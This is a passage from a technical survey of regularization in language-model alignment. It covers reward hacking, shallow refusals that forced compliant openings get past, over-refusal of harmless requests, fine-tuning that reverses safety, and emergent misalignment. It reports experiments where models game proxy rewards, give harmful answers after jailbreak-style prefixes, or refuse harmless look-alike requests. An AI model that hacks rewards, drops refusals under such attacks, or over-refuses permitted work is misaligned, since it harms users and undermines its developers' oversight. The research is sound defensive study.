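If the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward and the chi-squared divergence is 1, a proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees some real improvement. The divergence compares how often the trained and reference policies reach each situation and take each action. In one of the paper's traffic simulations, cars trained on a flawed reward stop indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026)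 gives the matching penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, so a less reliable proxy needs stronger regularization.

Huang and colleagues combine the chi-squared and KL penalties. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), and also clips extreme values. If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy makes no response more than 1 + R/β times as likely as it was under the reference. With KL alone, the limit is exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11 with the combined penalty and about 22,000 with KL alone.

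Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four possible answers. Let the reference give a safe answer half the time, an excellent one and a bad one 0.05% each, and useless ones otherwise. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons misses both rare answers about 14% of the time, and the reward model may then confuse them. Suppose it scores the bad answer 1, the safe one 0.5 and the others 0. At the optimum, the safe and bad answers have these probabilities:

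| β | Safe, KL only | Bad, KL only | Safe, combined penalty | Bad, combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 94% | 3% | 87% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | almost 0% | almost 100% | 99% | 1.2% |

With KL alone, the safe answer reaches at most 94% whatever the β, and too small a β gives very bad results. The combined penalty works over a wider range, but it would hold back the excellent answer just as firmly if the reward model had scored that answer correctly.

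The combined KL and chi-squared penalty therefore keeps behaviours that are rare in the reference model rare, whether good or bad, but it can still nearly eliminate a common behaviour that scores badly. A chi-squared penalty without the KL term can even give low-scoring responses a probability of exactly zero.

### Tests of the stronger penalty

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs:

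| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears with long training and a small β. Some of that advantage comes from stronger regularization overall, since χPO stayed closer to the reference in KL at the same β. The comparison did not include DPO with a β above 0.05.

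χPO may also be less prone than DPO to making both responses in a pair less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) argues this from theory, though it also argues that χPO is more prone to the problem than the paper's own method.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* tests the Rényi divergences, a wider family of penalties in which order 1 is KL and order 2 is log(1 + χ²). The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and made the proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising its size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. Under KL, gold reward rose and then collapsed. Under orders 2 to 10, it mostly rose and leveled off.

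The experiments used β = 1 throughout, and a Rényi divergence above order 1 is never smaller than KL, so the higher orders penalized any given policy at least as much as KL did. Raising rewards to the 8th power turns a score of 2 into 256, which makes β = 1 a much weaker restraint on high-scoring responses. A larger β might have prevented some of the collapse under KL.

In a second experiment, the extreme scores came from the reward model itself. A small Qwen model learned to produce token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored highly, even when they decoded to nonsense. With a KL penalty, the reward kept rising while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both scores tended to rise together and then level off. The rewards under KL had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, a weaker property than the heavy tails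 in the theorem by Kwa and colleagues. Still, the result suggests that a reward model can give no extreme scores on ordinary text but produce them once a policy is trained to maximize its score.

A limit on the probability ratio could also keep the teacher from falling silent so often. If Mixtral falls silent in one conversation in 22,000, a limit of 11 would hold the agent to at most about one in 2,000. The limit loosens as the total available reward grows, so a long task that gives a reward at every step would need a larger β. The limit also protects much less against errors the imitator makes often. If the imitator deletes files 1% of the time, the same limit allows the agent to delete them up to 11% of the time. Cohen and colleagues used only KL budgets, so their experiment does not show whether a chi-squared penalty would have kept the teacher talking.

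## How far into a response refusals and rules reach

A chat model that refuses a harmful request may answer it in full if software forces the response to begin with words of agreement. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to shallow alignment, meaning tuning that changes a model's output distribution mainly in the first few tokens of a response. Much of this brittleness probably arises because training rarely covers responses that begin this way. The KL penalty may also contribute, because it discourages changes to later tokens, but the regularized objective predicts brittle refusals only for some rewards and values of β.

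### The optimum after a given opening

Split a response into its opening words h and the rest, z. The tilted distribution gives the whole response the probability

π_ref(h) · π_ref(z | h) · exp(r(h, z)/β) / Z

Dividing by the total for all responses that begin with h cancels π_ref(h) and Z:

π*(z | h) = π_ref(z | h) · exp(r(h, z)/β) / Z_h

Here Z_h makes the probabilities of the continuations add up to one. After any opening, the best policy is the reference model's distribution over continuations, reweighted by the part of the reward that still depends on the continuation. If every continuation scores the same, the tuned model continues exactly as the reference would. If turning back to a refusal scores higher by some gap, the odds of turning back rise by a factor of exp(gap/β). The rarity of the opening makes no difference, because π_ref(h) has canceled.

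*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) states the equivalent rule for a single token v:

log [π*(v) / π_ref(v)] = [Q(v) − V] / β, with V = β log Σ π_ref(u) · exp(Q(u)/β)

Q(v) is the value of continuing optimally after v, and V is the value before choosing a token. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a simpler value, the average reward if the reference model finished the response. This average can differ widely from V. If the reference model turns back 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 when it does and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.01, but V at β = 0.1 is 0.54.

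Suppose that the reference model refuses a harmful request at once 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time it starts to comply, and in one in a hundred of those cases it turns back and refuses. Any refusal scores 1 and a harmful answer scores 0. The table gives the share of harmful answers at the optimum:

| β | Among all responses | Among responses that start to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 69% | 99% |
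| 1 | 45% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

At β = 0.2, the model would look fairly safe in an ordinary test but would still give a harmful answer 40% of the time after a compliant opening. At β = 0.1, it would nearly always switch to refusing. Fairly strong regularization should therefore leave refusals somewhat brittle, because the reference model rarely makes that switch.

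The reward matters more than β. If the reward model gives a score of 0 to every response that starts to comply, even one that later refuses, the tuned model completes the harmful answer 99% of the time after such an opening, at any β. At β = 0.1, an ordinary test would find harmful answers only 0.01% of the time, so it could not distinguish this model from one that starts to comply and then refuses.

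Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the optimum directly in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*. Their training-free method, SEA, starts with a response from the reference model and repeatedly adjusts the scores of all its tokens together, following the gradient of log π_ref + r/β with added noise. With enough steps, it should sample from the tilted distribution. The researchers forced responses to 50 harmful requests to begin with harmful openings of three lengths. Best-of-N produced more harmful responses as the openings grew longer, while SEA's rate stayed stable. With an instruction-tuned model of 1 billion parameters, SEA produced no harmful responses at any of the three lengths.

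Best-of-N can choose only among continuations that the model writes. If 1% of them turn back, a group of 32 contains at least one only 28% of the time. SEA does not have this limit, but it stops well before its samples settle into the tilted distribution. In a test without forced openings, SEA reduced harmful responses from 66% to 6%, and a version without the reward gradient still reduced them to 20%, so much of the gain may come from the search procedure. The method also moved most token positions about 5 nats for one request, so the result does not show what strong regularization would do.

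### Why the first tokens are a cheap place to change

The penalty adds up the divergence at every token, averaged over the openings that the tuned model produces. In the example above, a model can reach a 99% refusal rate by changing only its opening, at a divergence of about 1.1 nats. If it kept the reference's openings and learned to switch to a refusal after starting to comply, the same rate would require about 3.1 nats, because it would almost always have to make a switch that the reference makes about once in a hundred times. Changing the opening keeps the divergence this low only if the reference model continues a refusal once it has begun, so that the later tokens need no change.

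Qi and colleagues showed that even base models rarely give harmful answers when their responses begin with a refusal. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma-7B base model to 85.4%. When the researchers made every response begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The tuned versions rely heavily on such openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

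Training a model to refuse even after it has started to comply would add little to the penalty, however. Suppose a tuned model starts to comply in only 1% of responses. Raising its chance of then switching to a refusal from 1% to 99% adds 4.5 nats in those cases, or 0.045 nats averaged over all responses. The gain in average reward is also a hundred times smaller than if every response started with compliance, so the ratio of reward gained to penalty added is the same.

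### Divergence by token position

Qi and colleagues also measured where in a response tuned models differ from their base models. They paired each HEx-PHI instruction with a harmful answer written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At each position in the answer, they computed the KL divergence from the tuned model's next-token distribution to the base model's. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later. They conclude that safety tuning uses most of its KL budget on those first few tokens.

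The penalty limits a different divergence from the one measured here. It averages over the tuned model's own responses, which almost never resemble these harmful answers. The comparison also starts from the base model, so it includes any changes from supervised fine-tuning. Isolating the effect of preference tuning would require the same curve with the reference model in place of the base model.

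Low divergence at later positions can still add up. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the divergence between the tuned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 nats per token at the start to about 0.5 later. A hundred later tokens at 0.5 nats would total 50 nats, far more than the first few tokens contribute. Many of the differences were in punctuation, formatting and common words, so the total does not show how much of the divergence affects safety.

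Bach and colleagues then amplified the differences during generation by lowering the scores of tokens that the base model favored more than the tuned model did, in proportion to the gap. For those tokens, this is the logit-mixing formula for approximating other values of β, with the base model as the reference and a weight λ above 1, so it roughly imitates a smaller β. After harmful openings of four tokens, the method reduced the rate of harmful responses from 47.5% to 0.2%.

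This fits the conditional formula if tuning had already made the model somewhat more likely to turn back after such openings. But the divergence from the base model also rose to between 6 and 10 per token. A change that large could garble the text, which would also make it harmless. Most scores on general benchmarks moved by no more than about two percentage points, but those benchmarks mainly use multiple-choice or short answers, so they would not reveal poor long responses.

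### What training can learn about later tokens

Qi and colleagues offer an explanation for shallow refusals that does not depend on β. People who write demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at once rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no feedback on what to do after one. If it starts to comply once in 10,000 responses and then refuses in 1% of those cases, only one response in a million provides evidence that refusing partway through earns a higher reward.

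In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) shows that the training gradient at each position equals the covariance between the response's expected harm, given the text so far, and the change in the weights that would make the sampled token more likely. Past the "harm horizon", where the text so far has already determined how harmful the response is, the gradient is zero because every continuation scores the same. If turning back at some position would still reduce the harm, that position is before the horizon, and training can supply a signal there when it samples such text.

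*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation, based on the tendency of base models to continue whatever they have begun. When a model is already nearly certain of the next token of a refusal, training on that token changes little. If the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token distribution is at most a constant times √(2ε). Supervised fine-tuning and DPO should therefore mainly change the early tokens at first.

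The theorem assumes that a model becomes nearly certain of the next token after the first few positions. The researchers tested this on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did become more certain after the first few positions, but their average probabilities leveled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the bound is too loose to show that later gradients are small.

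Unlike the other methods, DPO trains on later positions in harmful answers, because its data can include those answers as rejected responses. But the loss depends only on the total log-ratio, so lowering the log-probability of the first token by 10 nats changes the loss as much as lowering each of ten tokens by 1 nat. At β = 0.1, a pair has lost nearly half of its initial influence at a gap of 10 nats and about 90% at 30 nats, and changes to the opening alone could produce either gap. With a smaller β, the gap must be wider before a pair loses the same share of its influence. This might push the change deeper into the response, though the loss doesn't require it.

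### Training on harmful openings

If missing examples cause shallow refusals, adding them should help. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 recovery examples, each consisting of a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to predict only the refusal. Half the time there was no harmful opening, and otherwise its length was between 1 and 100 tokens. They also trained the model to reproduce its own earlier answers to ordinary requests. The table gives the share of harmful responses when they forced the response to begin with part of a harmful answer:

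| Length of harmful opening | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. All the openings in the table are within the range of lengths seen in training, but the model also became more resistant to attacks that add misleading text to the prompt or change the sampling settings.

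These results show that a small amount of data can deepen refusals, but they don't show that the original training neglected harmful openings. A single reward gap could explain how the original chat model behaves both with and without them. If the chat model answers harmfully 0.5% of the time without a forced opening, tuning has divided the base model's odds of a harmful answer by about 435. The same factor would give the observed 51.5% after a ten-token opening if the base model completed the harmful answer 99.8% of the time, which is plausible. Testing the base model with the same openings would help distinguish between the two explanations.

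Qi and colleagues also gave each token position its own β when fine-tuning a chat model further. The chat model served as the reference. Their loss multiplies the usual gradient for a token by

2σ( −β_t · log [π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t)] )

where both probabilities are conditional on the text so far. They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become 20 times as likely as under the reference, its gradient falls to 0.5% of normal where β_t is 2, but only to 85% where it is 0.1. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, this constraint kept Llama's rate of harmful answers at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for standard fine-tuning. Strong regularization on five tokens was enough to preserve most refusals, so the effect of β on a disposition depends partly on where in the response the penalty applies.

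### Models that diverge further into the response

Later training methods have produced models that still differ greatly from their starting models well past the opening of a response. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 15,000 training examples with harmless requests that look dangerous. The answers distinguish safe from unsafe readings of the request and help with the safe one. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on a mix of some of these examples and general instruction data.

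They then measured the divergence from the base models along 1,000 refusals of harmless requests. After the first five tokens, the divergence stayed higher in their models than in the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. They interpret this as deeper alignment. But because the measurement follows unwarranted refusals, the later divergence may reflect a tendency to stop refusing and help. The developers' models also had different training data, so a comparison with a model trained on the general data alone would have better isolated the effect of the new examples.

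*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A language model graded whether the reasoning recognized harmful intent, whether the reasoning and the answer avoided harmful content, whether they were consistent, and whether the answer was useful. The trained models' divergence from their starting points stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but stayed low on general prompts.

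These rewards depend on the whole text, so a choice late in the response can still affect the score. By the conditional formula, the tuned model should keep differing from the reference at later positions. The researchers set β to 0.001 for most models and 0.01 for one with 671 billion parameters. A penalty this small barely restrains the optimum, so it probably had little influence. The low divergence on general prompts may instead come from their other safeguards, such as training on general reasoning problems and removing the part of each safety update that conflicted with them.

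### Rules that must hold throughout a response

The same analysis applies to rules of the form "if the instructions say X, do Y". If training rewarded following a rule and breaking it equally, the tuned model should have the same odds of following it as the reference model.

Suppose the instructions tell a model to answer in French. The reference model obeys 90% of the time after a short message but only 60% of the time after a long English document. If tuning rewards French only after short messages, and each prompt has a separate prior, the rate after long documents stays at 60% at every β. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so tuning on short messages may also raise the rate after long documents.

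A tuned model can also stop following a rule partway through a response. The first few words usually determine which language an answer is in, but a rule against naming a certain company applies to every sentence. Suppose the reference model breaks that rule in 2% of sentences, responses have 50 sentences, and β is 0.5. If the first violation lowers the reward by 1 point and later ones don't lower it further, the tuned model's chance of breaking the rule is 0.6% in the first sentence, and 0.3% in the last if it hasn't broken the rule by then. After one violation, the chance returns to 2% because further violations don't affect the reward. If every violation lowers the reward by 1 point, the chance is 0.3% in every sentence.

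In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They instructed a model to assess the user's intent, write either COMPLY or REFUSE, and then reply. In one version, the reward is 1 if the label is correct and any reply follows, so once the model has written the label, only whether it replies can still affect the reward.

As the formula predicts, the trained model diverged from the untrained one, given the same instructions, throughout the assessment, most strongly near the label and gradually less over the reply. Even before training, replies were always safe when the researchers forced the label to be REFUSE. Training only the tokens up to the label also improved safety. However, when they overwrote the label in a trained model, the replies were still more robust than before training. The formula does not predict that change for a reward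 that ignores the reply's content. It may have occurred because their default training method reinforced every token in a successful response.

Explicit labels make the decision to refuse easier to train and inspect, but refusals can still be shallow because a forced label can steer the reply. Refusals can also depend on superficial features of a request, so they may extend to harmless requests that share those features. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) intervened inside models and concluded that refusals often rest on shallow mechanisms without deep reasoning.

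### Refusing harmless requests

Refusing a harmless request because it looks dangerous is called over-refusal. Tuning can cause it if the learned reward favors refusals too broadly. Suppose the reference model refuses 60% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones that look similar. The learned reward for refusing is 1 higher than for answering on harmful requests and, by mistake, 0.3 higher on harmless ones. The optimal refusal rates are:

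| β | Harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 13% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 51% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 96% |

Below β = 0.3, weakening regularization further adds little safety but greatly increases over-refusal. If the reward instead favored answering harmless requests, lowering β would reduce over-refusal.

Ma and colleagues' experiment shows that refusals can spread to requests outside the training data. Half of their training conversations were harmless, but these were ordinary chats, not harmless requests that looked dangerous. With the new instructions alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe responses in 66.3% of multi-turn attacks. Training on the label reward raised this to 90.4%, but it also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 8.0% to 20.4% on one test and from 33.8% to 54.4% on another. If each prompt had its own separate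 prior, training would not have changed those refusal rates. Using a larger share of harmless conversations reduced over-refusal only slightly.

Sun and colleagues had more success with harmless requests that look dangerous, which they took from *FalseReject*. Their 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests before training and 47.7% after training without these examples. When they added the examples and rewarded the model for recognizing that the requests were harmless and answering them, it refused 22.3%. Its average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. Zhang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on such examples also helped. Their Llama-3 8B model went from giving at least partly helpful answers to 57% of harmless requests that looked dangerous to 99%, and its scores on four safety tests did not fall.

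None of these experiments on over-refusal or explicit decisions varied β. Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning without a KL penalty, Sun and colleagues kept β fixed for each model, and Ma and colleagues changed the reward, the instructions and the data mixture. A controlled sweep would vary only β and test each model on harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and responses with forced openings. It would also need both rules that training rewarded and rules it did not, to show whether behaviour returns to the reference model's odds on the unrewarded ones.

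## How easily further training undoes what was learned

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model again after preference tuning. This further training can remove a refusal from the weights, whereas forcing the first few words of a response can get around the refusal without changing them. If a strong KL penalty kept the model close to its reference, later training would seem to need only a small change to return it there. Weaker regularization might therefore make new behaviour more durable.

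A simple calculation supports this idea. In the earlier example, where the reference model refused 30% of the time, the optimal refusal rate was 98% at β = 0.1 and 99.99% at β = 0.05. Suppose someone then trains both models on compliant answers, and this training changes only the log-odds of refusing. The slope of the loss with respect to those log-odds equals the current refusal rate, so the log-odds fall at a nearly constant speed while refusals remain common. The β = 0.05 model starts from higher log-odds and needs about 70% more training to return to 30%. In a real network, training changes many things at once, and the experiments do not show such a simple relationship.

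### Elasticity as a matter of data volume

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They treat a trained model as a way of compressing its training data. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Learning to predict text is therefore equivalent to learning to compress it. They also assume that a model trained on several datasets predicts an average of them, weighted by size.

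They then add a small amount of new data and calculate how quickly the compression of the other datasets changes. For pretraining data D₁ and alignment data D₂, the result is

rate of change for D₂ ≈ constant × (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of change for D₁

With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 20 million tokens of alignment data, compression would change about 100,000 times faster for the alignment data than for the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force barely stretches the stiff spring, which represents the pretraining data, but stretches the weak one a long way. They conclude that a little further training damages alignment long before it damages what the model learned in pretraining.

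This prediction of elasticity depends on data volume and does not include β. It would be the same for two models tuned on the same 270,000 preference pairs, one at β = 0.01 and the other at β = 1, even if they ended up at very different distances from the reference. Elasticity also pulls a model toward the base model, whereas the usual penalty keeps it near its supervised fine-tuned checkpoint.

The theorem also simplifies training by pooling all the data, so the order of the stages makes no difference, and by assuming that the new data are statistically independent of the old. That assumption fails when the new data include unsafe answers to prompts that alignment training covered, because those answers directly contradict the safe ones.

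### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, saving three checkpoints along the way. They then trained earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones, and vice versa.

Training backward gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large (0.227 against 0.323 for Llama 3 8B on general instructions) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama 2 7B on questions about common falsehoods). But the two directions used different target texts, which may differ in how hard they are to predict. If later checkpoints write more varied answers, forward training will have a higher loss even without any pull toward the base model.

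The second prediction, rebound, is that more thoroughly aligned models lose their alignment faster. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of either positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the first kind started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The drop was steep at first and then leveled off. It was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

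The same pattern appeared when the models were trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second. This is consistent with a pull back toward pretrained behavior from either direction, but there is a simpler possible explanation. Training on 10,000 positive reviews also teaches a model how to write film reviews, which could help it learn to write negative ones. That would explain why the most heavily trained models overshot the others, which is harder to explain by a pull toward a shared starting point.

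These experiments always began with supervised fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues used DPO only in a follow-up test on film reviews, to reverse what supervised fine-tuning had taught, and they observed rebound there too. The results therefore do not show how durable a preference-tuned disposition is.

### Whether distance makes behaviour durable

Rebound contradicts the simple calculation, because more training in the first stage made the behaviour easier to reverse. More training probably moved the models farther from their starting points, but Ji and colleagues varied the number of examples and did not match models by KL divergence. A low β could move a model the same distance but change it in different ways.

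The effects of earlier training can remain after the behaviour it taught has been reversed. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models whose behaviour scores had returned to the base model's level. These models still gave the first-stage training data a higher probability than the base model did, and those with more first-stage training relearned the behaviour faster. Two models that behave alike on a test can therefore respond differently to further training.

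Measurements of reversal speed are also easy to distort. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, or in the opposite order. At first, 40 safe examples sharply reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions, and another round of risky training barely brought them back. But the safe answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, risky training could make the model harmful again, which suggests that the safe behavior's apparent durability had come largely from this difference in style.

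On this evidence, moving a model further from the reference does not reliably make a chosen behaviour more durable. It does make the model's other behaviour harder to predict, because a weak penalty leaves more room for changes unrelated to the reward. A direct test would tune models on the same preferences at several values of β, record the KL divergence each one reached, and count the opposing examples needed to return each to its original behaviour.

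### Which examples move a model back

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, extend elasticity from whole datasets to individual training examples. They suspected that examples with large gradients, where the aligned model's prediction differs most from the target, do the most to reverse alignment. To test this, they fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a dataset of harmless instructions. They chose the examples with the largest gradients, examples near the median, or a random sample:

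| Model | Examples | Successful attacks | KL, base model | KL, aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Near the median | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Near the median | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

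Before further training, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against Qwen and 3.2% against Llama. Training on the examples with the largest gradients reduced safety the most and left both models closest to their base models. It also moved the models farthest from their aligned starting points, so distance alone might explain the loss of safety.

Many of these examples asked for very short answers, while the aligned models tended to write long ones. Learning to be brief could make a model resemble its base model for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, Bach and colleagues found that clipping large gradients was not enough to preserve safety, which suggests that the content of the examples matters as well as the size of the updates. In further tests, training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety best but lowered average task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. All of this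 training was supervised fine-tuning on harmless data.

### Emergent misalignment

Further training can also change behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, the first reported case of emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result and tested 12 open models ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. After training on insecure code, the largest model completed a sentence about being betrayed with a plan to threaten the person with a gun. When trained on secure code instead, it wrote that it would end the friendship.

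Emergent misalignment appeared consistently in only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models that started better aligned deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60. This resembles rebound, but a model with a higher starting score can also drop further. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

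If a return to the base model were the only cause, the misaligned model should do worst on the same questions as the base model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared the two models' harmlessness question by question and found an average correlation of about 0.3, so the base model's scores explained only about 9% of the variation. The fine-tuning data must also matter. The persona account discussed earlier attributes the spread of misalignment to a change of character, but Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this because misalignment was strongest on prompts similar to the training data.

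### A penalty toward the aligned model

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can use a KL penalty in the opposite role, with the aligned model as the reference. Strong regularization then protects alignment instead of limiting it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this in supervised fine-tuning with the loss

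prediction loss on the new data + λ · KL divergence from the aligned model

As with β, a larger λ means stronger regularization. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, covering code, law, medicine and security. A language model then judged the trained models' answers to general questions and to new questions from the training subject. Averaged over the four datasets, the shares of misaligned answers were:

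| λ | General questions | Questions from the training subject |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

With the penalty at λ = 0.1, misalignment on general questions fell by 91%, while the narrow behaviour targeted in training fell by only 46%. At λ = 0.3, the penalty removed most of both. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern at λ = 0.1. Each figure comes from a single run per dataset, so small differences may be due to chance.

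Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty only on the fine-tuning examples, yet it also protected answers to unrelated questions. It can do this because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. The result suggests that the broad change in behavior requires larger shifts on the training examples than the penalty allows.

### The cost to harmless learning

To measure how much this protection hinders new learning, Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which the usual symbols swap meanings, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three altered versions from about zero to between 30% and 38%. With the penalty at λ = 0.1, accuracy stayed at zero or 1%. The penalty caused no such problem on arithmetic with the normal meanings.

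The penalty also did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese. The model's score rose from zero to 41.6% without the penalty and to 44.6% with it. The answers come from the passages, so the original model may already have given their words a reasonable probability. Learning a new meaning for the plus sign incurs a much larger penalty, because the model has to make answers likely that originally had almost no probability.

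Kaczér and colleagues also ran one test with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on grade-school mathematics, which does not cause misalignment, at several values of β:

| β | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.3% | 6.49 |
| 0 | 90.7% | 8.95 |
| 0.1 | 87.7% | 8.46 |
| 0.3 | 78.3% | 7.57 |
| 1 | 61.3% | 6.04 |

Stronger regularization reduced learning, as the Bayesian formula predicts. But at β = 1, the model's reward was lower after training than before. The tilted distribution, which is the optimum, never has a lower average reward than the reference model, so this run must have missed it. Some of the reward lost under a strong penalty can therefore come from how training implements the penalty.

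Mixing in a little ordinary data protected the model with smaller drawbacks. Kaczér and colleagues added harmless conversations equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data. They left out refusals and chose conversations that an aligned model predicted much better than misaligned models did. Misalignment on general questions fell to about 1%, while the narrow behaviour stayed at the level seen without regularization. The model gave incoherent answers more often than with the KL penalty, though less often than with no protection.

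### When the penalty stops

The protection from a KL penalty may last only while the penalty is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite an experiment from *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but minimal further training without the penalty brought it back. Soligo's group also found that a model can become generally misaligned with smaller weight changes than it needs to become misaligned in only one subject, and that general misalignment is the more stable solution. If so, a penalty can keep a model's misalignment narrow, but ordinary training after the penalty is removed drifts toward general misalignment.

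*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the protection lasted longer. Subliminal learning occurs when a model trained on another model's outputs picks up a trait that those outputs do not visibly express. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue number sequences or solve mathematics problems. They removed every output that mentioned the animal and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. This student model often became more likely to name the animal as its favorite.

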